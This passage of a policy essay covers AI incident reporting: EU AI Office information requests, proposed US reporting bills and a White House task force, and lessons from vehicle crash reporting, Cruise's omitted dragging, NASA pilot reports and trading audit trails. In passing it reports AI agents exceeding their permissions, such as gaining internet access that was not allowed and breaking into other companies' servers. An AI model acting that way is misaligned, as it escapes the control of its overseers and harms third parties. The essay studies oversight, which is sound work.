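On 29 August, the European Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests set a deadline and that providers risk a fine for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers don't settle the matter, the AI Office can evaluate the model. One set of requests went to developers of very advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The Commission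 did not name the recipients.

On 14 October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests because the AI Office considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) relays the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but had not verified it independently. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, described the requests in Dublin that day but did not name the companies.

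Virkkunen was more open in Lisbon in November. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had filed incident reports, but these did not give the Commission an overall picture, partly because the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. She also said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

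In its November questions, the Commission in effect asked for a routine report, including the totals that incident reports leave out. It could ask for the same figures every quarter, which would be more useful than asking after each scandal.

The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or in January if the decision was delayed. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of early December 2026, the Commission has announced no formal proceedings and has fined nobody, although news reports often call this an investigation.

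### Washington's demands

No general US federal law requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. Some older reporting duties, written for other purposes, do apply. CNA explains that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and that all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. The securities rule is mainly useful when the company that suffers the breach has shareholders. A developer whose agent breaks into someone else's server, takes no personal data and causes no large loss may not have to report it under any of these rules.

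Criminal law does not fill the gap either. Fischer and Presta note that the main US hacking statute requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself. Prosecutors could argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed a crime, according to CNA, but officials would still have to find out about the crime first.

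Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) reports that the bill would give developers seven days from discovery to notify the Department of Commerce, which would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours. Reportable incidents would include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine its operator's control; unauthorised access to model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves); and incidents involving possible chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber threats.

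The Hugging Face attack would almost certainly have been reportable under Moran's bill, because the bill covers attempts and requires no injury. The bill would also have covered an earlier incident in late May, when an OpenAI team saw an agent gain internet access that the company had not allowed. OpenAI would have had to report that incident to the Commerce Department by early June, about five weeks before the attack, though an official might not have understood the warning any better than OpenAI did.

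Moran thinks a bill limited to reporting has a better chance than a broad one. Two colleagues, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, included a similar duty in their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. A bill from Representative Ted Lieu would combine incident reports with a formal procedure for responding to them, with responses ranging from slowing a model down to shutting it off, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026). None of these has become law. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Moran would then have to reintroduce his.

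The White House has moved faster, but with less legal force. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the Super Intelligence Force said that AI developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the Force described this as a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The statement included no way of monitoring compliance and no penalty.

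Hoefer reports that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents. Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. This implies that the demand of 9 October was not already binding.

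The task force was created on 4 October and has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to send the president recommendations. Its vice chair, Scott Kupor, said in October that the government would not just wait for companies to say they had done their work, as MeriTalk reports in *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested outside audits, with officials able to check the results. For now, a developer that ignored the task force would break no law, but it would risk its relations with the White House, which may matter a great deal to a company seeking government contracts.

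The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of leading AI developers, warns against combining information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, because a mechanism meant to serve all three may be too broad to act on. Michael's process could easily have this problem if every report goes to a single inbox in Washington.

### Should reporting be compulsory?

Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should be compulsory because AI companies know far more about their models than governments do and may not want to disclose embarrassing events. A voluntary system also penalises companies for being open. Anthropic's detailed posts gave journalists and the White House plenty to criticise, while a developer that published nothing in 2026 has drawn less criticism. If every company had to report, being frank would put a company at less of a disadvantage against its rivals.

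Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also wants binding rules. Turan (2026), in *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*, reports his argument that the voluntary disclosure frameworks of recent years are no longer adequate. Amodei would also let the government block unsafe models, which goes well beyond requiring reports. He could be right even though Anthropic would gain if its competitors had to publish what it already publishes.

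*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues on national security grounds for a legally mandated incident regime for AI systems after deployment. It groups frontier AI development with civilian nuclear power, aviation and some dangerous biological research as "security-critical" sectors. The comparison is reasonable, but the Hugging Face agents were still in testing, so a regime that began at deployment would not have covered them.

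Google made the best-known industry case for restraint in comments to the Trump administration in March 2025. According to Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump*, it asked the government to avoid "overbroad disclosure requirements" such as those the EU was then considering. A broad duty costs money and can produce thousands of reports that nobody reads. Google's position is weaker now in one respect, because its own models later broke into three companies and it made no announcement until a newspaper asked.

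A better argument for voluntary reporting is that people disclose more when they don't fear punishment. Convergence Analysis cites US aviation's confidential system for reporting near misses, which offers limited immunity to those who use it. The next section looks at how well that system works. A developer that faces a $1 million fine for each violation may have its lawyers write the shortest report the law allows. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack, which no law required it to publish, contains far more than SB 53 requires.

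The lack of a common standard is another reason to go slowly, although companies had several years to write one. After the German wiki incident, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing misaligned behaviour during training, testing or deployment, according to a Reuters report cited by PYMNTS. The Future of Life Institute's earlier review found no public framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. However, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had agreed through the Frontier Model Forum to share certain vulnerabilities and threats with each other.

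The events of 2026 suggest that a purely voluntary system depends too much on what companies choose to disclose. Legal duties also have limits, since the EU had one in place and Virkkunen still learned of some cases from the newspapers. It seems best to require a short notice whenever an agent leaves its permitted environment, and to rely on confidentiality and lighter penalties to get the longer explanation. Convergence Analysis takes a similar view, treating compulsory reports as a minimum and using confidential voluntary channels to gather information that the law can't require companies to give.

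### What GovAI and others would change

According to Hoefer, the 2026 GovAI paper *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and encouraging candid, early reports.

Adding near misses as a trigger for reporting would considerably change the table at the start of this section, because the state laws and the AI Act both require a report only after harm or something close to it. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to a running hacking test, which they decided did not need to be stopped. If near misses had been reportable within New York's 72 hours, a report would have been due by the end of June, eleven days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Writing the report might itself have helped, since somebody would have had to explain to a senior person why the test was still running.

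Near-miss reports would have to be easy to file, or companies would argue that events didn't qualify. Arnold and Llerena suggest a light reporting duty for a wide range of events and a heavier one for the most serious. The wide category would cover events likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks, for example because they were unexpected or revealed an advanced ability to hack. The principle is sensible, but a company can always claim that an event didn't surprise it. Arnold and Llerena therefore want an agency to be able to write and revise detailed rules, so that it can take a kind of event off the list once everybody understands it.

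Candour is harder to require by law, because a frank report also helps anyone suing the developer. A legislature could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence but still let them demand the underlying logs and emails. Writing a frank report would then not increase the developer's legal risk, because plaintiffs could already obtain the facts in it. The protection should cover only reports that arrive on time and prove to be honest. Victims may still object, because a small company with a damaged server, for example, would have to search millions of log entries for facts that the developer had already explained in a one-page report.

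Arnold and Llerena propose smaller incentives that would be easier to pass. During an emergency, a company could send a simple notice and provide the details after it has fixed the problem. The law could also let companies anonymise and combine their reports, so that governments get the information without punishing anyone for finding a problem. Anonymity would weaken accountability, however, because an official can't question a developer without knowing which one it is. It would be better to give the regulator the name and withhold it from the public.

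*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes systems that also take reports from users, victims and anyone else who knows about an incident. SB 53 has such a channel for members of the public, but the same narrow definition of an incident applies to their reports. The four researchers who investigated the German wiki could have used a channel like this if the law had counted what they found as an incident.

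Reports also need to reach officials who can act on them. Arnold and Llerena worry that some states restrict how officials may share what companies tell them about internal use, so a finding that matters to national security could stay with an Illinois office that has no power to respond. They would let states pass such findings to the federal government. They also point to Article 78(5) of the AI Act, which allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Most of the developers are American, so until the United States has a federal law, its officials may have to ask the EU about incidents at companies in their own country.

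## What road vehicles, aviation and trading show

Reporting duties for AI developers are so new that there is little evidence of how well they work, but other fields have more experience. Pilots have sent NASA confidential accounts of their own mistakes since 1976, and US companies have had to report crashes involving automated driving since 2021. In the stock market, where computers place most orders, regulators spent more than a decade building a single record of who ordered what.

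### Crashes that companies must report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its current crash-reporting order, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person pays attention throughout.

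| What happened in the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an air bag opened, or a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| A truck towed a vehicle away | 5 calendar days | No report |
| Damage probably above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
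| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

A crash counts only if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Without those 30 seconds, a crash could be left out of the figures because the software had handed control back to the driver just before the impact.

The deadline starts when the company receives "notice" of the crash. Notice includes information from any source, such as a lawsuit or a news story, even if the company has not verified it. A similar definition would settle most arguments about when an AI developer discovered an incident.

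Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes to NHTSA. The agency's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this required them to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Companies also tended to telephone about the worst crashes anyway. A deadline should depend on how quickly the recipient will act. A bank that can freeze a stolen payment needs the report in less than a day, while an agency that won't open the file until the following week can allow more time.

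NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a monthly report when they had nothing to report. This saves some work, but a company that forgets to report now looks the same as one that had no crashes.

The order names 106 companies. NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year, of which 5,425 are first reports on automated driving systems, 3,704 are first reports on driver assistance and the rest are updates. At two hours each, the reports cost about $2.4 million a year in staff time, or roughly $250 a report. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

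In May 2026, NHTSA asked to keep collecting the reports for another three years and turned down several proposals to widen the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it argues that near-miss reports would add to companies' workload, and that outside verification would delay information it wants while the evidence is fresh. The agency looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports criticises the agency for not doing more about under-reporting, and for no longer requiring a report when a car using driver assistance is towed but the crash meets none of the other criteria.

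### Why a crash count is not a crash rate

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, reported 69 crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) gives these figures and also reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. The number of crashes rose because the cars drove many more miles.

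Some of the fall in the crash rate probably comes from the June 2025 amendment's new reporting threshold rather than from better driving. For example, Waymo no longer has to report a crash in which a driver bumps into a stationary robotaxi and causes $600 of damage. Such minor bumps may have made up a good part of the earlier figures, since 82 of the 186 crashes in 2026 happened while the Waymo was stopped.

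NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far they drive, so its data contain no crash rates. The agency regards the order as an early warning of defects and can ask for mileage when it investigates. That's reasonable for an investigator, but a city council deciding whether to allow robotaxis has to get the mileage elsewhere, often from the company.

Companies also differ in what share of their cars' crashes they learn about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to report them. Suppose two manufacturers' driver-assistance systems are each involved in 200 reportable crashes over the same mileage. The first learns of 190 from its cars' data, and the second learns of 40 from its customers. The first manufacturer's cars would look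 nearly five times as dangerous, although both have the same crash rate.

The evidence that the order has made roads safer is thin. NHTSA credits the driver-assistance reports with informing numerous investigations, and Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the federal government is writing new requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Waymo calculates that its cars had no crashes with serious injuries in 67 million miles in Los Angeles, and that human drivers would have had eleven over the same distance there. But the company's own comparison covers only the places and conditions in which its cars operate, and it doesn't show whether reporting contributed to the result.

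In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways, the toughest action of the year. According to Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026), the department's stated reason was that the cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones. The federal order mostly does not cover such behavior. A car that drives between road workers without touching anyone has not had a crash under NHTSA's definition, so Waymo would not have to report it.

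### California's disengagement reports

California once tried to measure something closer to near misses. Under the state's 2014 testing rules, companies had to report every year how many times an automated system disengaged because it detected a failure or the test driver had to take over for safety. They also reported their test mileage, so anyone could calculate a rate. For 2020, Waymo reported one disengagement roughly every 30,000 miles and Cruise one every 28,500, and journalists used the annual figures to rank the companies.

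The companies themselves were among the critics. Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, published an essay in 2020 called "The Disengagement Myth". A company had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety, and two companies could judge the same takeover differently. A thousand miles on empty suburban roads counted the same as a thousand miles in the centre of San Francisco. The most serious problem was that a company could improve its figure by telling its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which made the tests more dangerous. The reports also covered only testing, so they stopped once a company began to carry the public under a deployment permit.

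California's rules of April 2026 rely more on events that a car's computer can record. CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the data that companies must now provide in addition to collision reports. Software can identify hard braking by comparing the deceleration with a fixed limit, so nobody has to decide whether the event was important. These measures are also open to bias, since a company could reduce hard braking by making its cars stop too gently. It would be difficult, however, for a company to dismiss a report that an immobilised car had blocked a fire engine.

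The same lesson applies to AI agents. If a company judged its invoice agent by how often the finance manager intervened, the manager could improve the figure by checking the agent's work less. The number of payments the bank refused would be harder to manipulate.

### The 20 feet that Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over, dragging the woman about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

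Cruise's staff learned about the dragging within hours. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its response, found that more than 100 employees knew of it before the company met officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives planned to show the full video in those meetings without explaining it. They tried to play it, but their internet connection was poor, so the officials may not have seen the end, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

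Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the car's attempt to pull over. The version of the federal order then in force required a report within one day and an update within ten. Both described the human driver's collision and the Cruise car's braking. Cruise also gave journalists an account that ended with the car braking hard, and didn't correct it after learning more.

The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and obtained the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department everything on 3 October. The DMV disagreed and suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

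| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars |
| November 2023 | Cruise | Recalled 950 cars to change the software; Vogt, by then chief executive, resigned |
| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | Approved a penalty of $112,500 |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of extra reporting |
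| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | Obtained a $500,000 criminal fine and an admission that Cruise had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation |
| December 2024 | General Motors | Stopped funding the robotaxi business |

The fines came to about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more harm, because Cruise could no longer run the service it was selling. A regulator of AI agents that can only impose fines would therefore have less power over a large developer than one that can stop the developer's agents from operating.

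Cruise left the dragging out of its reports, but what it included was broadly accurate, so the omission was hard to spot. Someone who read only about the initial collision would reasonably blame the human driver, but the dragging revealed a defect that could injure somebody else. A better form would require an account of what the vehicle did between the first contact and its final stop. Cruise could then have omitted the dragging only by giving a false answer. A form for AI agents could require an account of everything the agent did between its first unauthorised action and the moment someone stopped it.

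Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, among other failings. Having several regulators helped in this case because one could pass on what another had not heard. Robotaxi companies in California still answer to more than one regulator. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the April 2026 rules leave the Public Utilities Commission's separate requirements in place. NHTSA, however, wants federal rules to replace what it calls a patchwork of state ones. Filing a single report would save companies time but leave the agencies with fewer versions to compare.

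### Pilots who report themselves

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded by asking pilots to report such mistakes. Few wanted to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports through its Aviation Safety Reporting System.

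A pilot who drifts above an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA a report of what happened. NASA stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name on it and returns it as proof of filing. Analysts read the report, call the pilot if they need more information, and remove anything that could identify the people involved. NASA can then warn airlines or the FAA of an urgent hazard and add the anonymous report to a public database. Controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also file reports.

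The FAA promises not to use these reports in enforcement, with exceptions for accidents and crimes. If it learns about the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension under certain conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate
- it involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years
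- the pilot can prove that he or she filed the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it

This is narrower than full immunity. It protects the person who made the mistake but not the airline, and it would not have covered the Cruise crash, because somebody was hurt.

NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. But nobody can use them to calculate how often a mistake happens, and NASA warns against treating the number of reports as a measure of frequency. People choose whether to file, and a pilot who suspects that a controller noticed the error has more reason to file than one who thinks nobody did. If reports of runway mistakes double in a year, pilots may be making twice as many, or a union may have reminded its members about the waiver.

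Other aviation records are more complete. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that the FAA's systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. One central system supplied most of the reports, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff provided 7% of the reports in the database and added details to another 7%. Bird strikes are easier to detect than misheard instructions because they often leave physical evidence, such as a dent or a dead bird.

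Flying has become far safer since 1976, and most people in aviation partly credit confidential reporting. How much it helped is unclear, because airlines also gained better engines, collision warnings and training over the same period. The stronger evidence comes from individual cases where a report led someone to correct a misleading chart or a confusing procedure.

Collecting reports also doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, then reviewed records for the airport and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other. In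 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had the data needed to find this pattern before the collision.

### Five months to explain half an hour

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by almost 1,000 points, much of it within minutes, and recovered most of the loss. Some shares briefly traded for a penny. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and its counterpart for futures published a joint explanation of this "flash crash" on 30 September, nearly five months later.

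The delay occurred even though computers had recorded practically every step. The records were spread across many exchanges and brokers, which used different formats and had clocks that did not agree. When thousands of orders arrive within a second, an investigator can't use mismatched timestamps to tell which sale caused which. Many records also identified the broker but not its customer, so staff had to ask each broker who was behind an order. Futures, which are contracts to buy or sell later at an agreed price, had separate records and a separate regulator.

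Much of the joint report concerned one large investor that had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program based its selling rate on trading volume, without regard to price or time. Other computers traded the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. The investor had chosen those settings, so a forum could ask the investor about them even though no person had approved each sale.

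The report did not mention Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. US prosecutors publicly named him in 2015, nearly five years after the crash, when they charged him with contributing to it by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, though economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

Regulators acted before they had the full explanation. In June 2010, the SEC approved rules that paused trading in individual shares after a sudden price move. Once safeguards like these make a repeat less dangerous, investigators can take more time to establish the cause.

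### The consolidated audit trail

The SEC voted in 2012 to require a single database of orders, the consolidated audit trail. Brokers and exchanges must record each order for US shares and share options from the moment it originates, along with every change, transfer, cancellation and trade. They must submit these records by 8 a.m. the next trading day and keep their clocks synchronised. Each customer has the same identifier across brokers, so an investigator can follow one trader through the whole market.

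Reporting began in 2020, after the first contractor missed its deadlines and lost the job. The system was not complete until 2024. It collects hundreds of billions of events on a typical day. Early estimates put the running cost of the central database at around $50 million a year, but by 2024 the budget was roughly $250 million. Brokers and exchanges argued over who should pay, and in 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's arrangement for dividing the cost.

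Others object to the database itself. A civil-liberties group sued in 2024, arguing that the government was searching the financial records of millions of people it didn't suspect of anything. Brokers worried that one break-in could expose everybody's trading. The SEC had already dropped its plan to collect social security numbers, and in February 2025 it stopped requiring individual customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Investigators can still see that the same person placed two orders, and can ask the broker for the name. This seems a good compromise, and it would suit logs of AI agents too.

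The database has made it easier to find out what happened, but the SEC still needs time to explain it. When shares in the retailer GameStop soared in January 2021, SEC staff could use the new records but did not publish their report until October. The database also excludes futures, so it would still omit the large sale of May 2010.

A complete record also helps little during an event if nobody reads the warnings. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders into the market, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before trading opened that morning, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

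The SEC required the chief executives of certain firms, including Knight, to certify every year that their firms' trading controls met its rules. It fined Knight $12 million and found that the firm's certificate did not meet the rule's requirements. Certification gives a regulator someone to question, but the person who signs may never have tested the controls.

### The three systems side by side

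Wei and Heim describe reporting systems in terms of seven choices: the system's goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how far the risk has developed, whether reporting is compulsory, how much anonymity reporters have, and what happens afterwards. They based the scheme on nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. The nine did not include road vehicles or finance, but the scheme fits both fairly well.

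| Choice | NHTSA's crash order | NASA's pilot reports | Consolidated audit trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Accountability for defects, with some learning | Learning | Accountability |
| Who reports to whom | 106 named companies to their regulator | Individual aviation workers to a body that can't punish them | Brokers and exchanges to a database that regulators search |
| Type of incident | Safety | Safety | None, because it covers every order |
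| How far the risk has developed | Actual harm or damage | Hazards and near misses | Any stage |
| Compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anonymity | The company is public, but it can ask to keep its narrative secret | NASA removes names | Customers have coded identifiers |
| What happens afterwards | Publication, investigation, recalls | Warnings and a public database | Investigation and prosecution |

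The audit trail fits the scheme least well because it is a routine report and the scheme is for incidents. The table also shows what each system lacks. NHTSA receives little information about near misses, NASA can't use its reports to count incidents, and the audit trail contains no explanations.

### Candour and its cost

If Cruise had described the dragging on 3 October, regulators could have asked other companies that week whether their cars would try to pull over with someone underneath. The description would also have helped the injured woman's lawyers. Wei and Heim found that systems which try to serve both learning and accountability are rare, since the two goals often call for opposite designs. The threat of a fine can discourage people from reporting their mistakes, but removing it may make them less careful.

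Immunity encourages the most disclosure, but it lets some careless people escape punishment, so the FAA restricts it to inadvertent mistakes by people with a clean record. Immunity is easier to justify for an engineer, who may lose a career over one error, than for a company, which profits from the system and chose how much to spend on safety. Under a general amnesty for companies, Cruise could have kept its permits by admitting what happened, even if its cars were still dangerous.

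Confidentiality leaves the penalty in place but limits who learns the facts. It works well when NASA removes a pilot's name and publishes the lesson. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes the company's name but lets the company ask it to withhold the narrative, which explains what the car did. NHTSA can refuse, and it tells companies to keep their requests narrow. When it does withhold the narrative, readers may learn from the rest of the form that a car hit a cyclist, but not why.

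Penalties for silence work only if somebody else can discover the omission. The Cruise crash badly injured someone, emergency crews came to the scene and the company had its own video, yet the DMV still needed ten days and another agency's help to discover what Cruise had left out. An AI agent that read a hospital's files at night might leave no witness. Even a large fine would do little to deter a developer that expected its silence to go undetected.

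US law bars lawyers from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, but they can generally use the factual records its investigators compile. The Board can therefore publish a frank opinion about the cause of an accident without deciding who pays damages. An AI investigation body could have the same protection.

Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose combining three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, individuals and organisations could report others voluntarily, and members of the public, journalists and watchdogs could also file reports. All reports would follow a common minimum standard. An independent agency, similar to the NTSB, would investigate the most significant cases. They base this partly on healthcare, where reliance on voluntary reporting left some incidents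 unreported and produced data that researchers couldn't compare.

The proposal is sound, though it leaves the contents of the reports for later work, and combining compulsory and confidential reporting can create two problems. If the regulator can search the confidential reports, few people will file them. If filing a confidential report excuses a company from filing a compulsory one, companies will choose the confidential channel. The FAA and NASA avoided the first problem by having a separate organisation hold the reports, and the second by excluding accidents from the confidential channel.

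An AI version could require a company to report the facts of an incident to its regulator, and penalise omissions. The company's engineers could separately tell an outside body like NASA what they had noticed and any mistakes they had made, without losing their jobs or any licences they hold. That might have helped at OpenAI in June 2026, if anyone there had doubts about letting the hacking test continue and the outside body could have acted before the attack in July.

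### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful idea from road vehicles is a trigger that doesn't depend on fault: companies report a crash if the automated system was on shortly before it. A similar rule for agents could require a report whenever a production database disappears and an agent had permission to change it during the previous hour. Investigators could then decide whether the agent was responsible. The rule would produce some irrelevant reports, but each would cost around $250, much less than losing a database.

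AI reporting could borrow the shared identifier from trading. If an agent kept the same identifier across every company's systems, investigators could link the logs of a developer, a deployer and an affected party without five months of correspondence. Synchronised clocks would also help.

Other parts of these systems depend on conditions that don't hold for AI agents. NHTSA can name 106 companies and the SEC can require every broker to register, but anyone with a laptop can run an open-weight agent. Even a billion share orders are easy to store in one format because each has a price, a quantity and a time. An agent's action may be an email, a deleted file or a telephone call, and reducing them all to the same few fields would lose most of the important information.

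Incident rates for AI agents also have no clear denominator. Crashes per million miles is a sensible rate because a mile is roughly the same for every car. But 1,000 tool calls to tidy a spreadsheet carry very different risks from 1,000 to move money, and a developer could halve its incident rate per call by splitting each task into twice as many calls. Incidents per completed task of a specific type, such as payments to suppliers, would be harder to manipulate, but regulators would need a separate rate for each type.

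The biggest difference from aviation is who reports. A pilot was there, remembers what seemed confusing, wants to keep flying and could die in the next accident. An agent has no licence to lose, so a promise of immunity gives it no reason to be frank. The promise has to protect the people around it, such as the engineer who saw the alert or the finance manager who switched off a check. Many of them will have been asleep when the agent acted, so they can explain the settings but not what happened at the time.

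Under a policy modelled on the FAA's, the invoice company might promise not to discipline anyone who reports an honest mistake within ten days, unless they have made a similar one recently. The manager could then admit in March that she had switched off the check on bank details because it kept rejecting genuine suppliers, and the company could repair it before the fraudster wrote. If she said nothing and the £48,000 went missing in the summer, the promise would no longer protect her.

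## Reports on military and intelligence use

NHTSA publishes crash reports and NASA publishes reports of pilots' mistakes, so a journalist or a rival company can read them and ask questions. A report on a military strike or a hacking operation may reveal a weapon's weaknesses, an informant or a way into an enemy's network. The public usually can't see such a report, at least for many years, so only a few people with access to secrets can question it. In the United States, these are mainly commanders, inspectors general and members of Congress.

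### Who asks the questions

A commander can question the operators the same night and ground a faulty drone before its next flight. But a commander who approved the mission has a reason to accept a reassuring answer.

An inspector general investigates a government department from within and can demand documents. The Defense Department's inspector general can read classified logs that are closed to journalists. However, the law lets the secretary of defense block an inquiry that touches on intelligence or sensitive operational plans, as long as the secretary explains the decision to Congress.

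Legislators are outside the department and control its money, so they come closest to a forum in Bovens's sense, a body that can question an actor and impose consequences. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would restrict officials' travel until they meet set objectives. But a senator who hears about a worrying strike in a classified briefing can't ask an outside engineer whether the explanation makes sense. Legislators may also find it harder to question contractors, who often know more about the software than the officers using it. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* mentions that President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House of congressional requests for information and to work with it on them.

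Secrecy also prevents most of the outside complaints that would alert overseers to a problem. If a military AI agent enters a company's server, the company may never learn who did it, so it can't complain to the right committee. Overseers with security clearances therefore have to look for problems themselves.

### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI makes national security decisions harder to oversee. These decisions are already a black box because outsiders can't see them. An AI system is a second one because even its users may not understand how it reached a result. When an agency uses AI to make secret decisions, the officials who oversee the agency on the public's behalf can see the decisions but may not get a good explanation of them.

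Suppose an intelligence agency suspects a man of smuggling weapons. If an analyst identified him without AI, a legislator with security clearance could ask why, and the analyst might mention two phone calls and a rented warehouse. If AI software flagged him, the analyst might only be able to say that the system gave him a high score, and the legislator would learn much less despite having the same clearance.

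Deeks's argument that AI deepens secrecy is persuasive, but it applies more to some systems than others. Unlike an analyst's hunch, software can leave a record of every input it used, and an investigator can run it again with one input removed. AI deepens secrecy most when nobody keeps the inputs or the exact version of the model. Deeks has suggested that Congress treat the riskiest uses of AI rather like covert action, which requires the president's written approval and notice to the intelligence committees. Legislators could then question a senior official, though that official might not understand the model.

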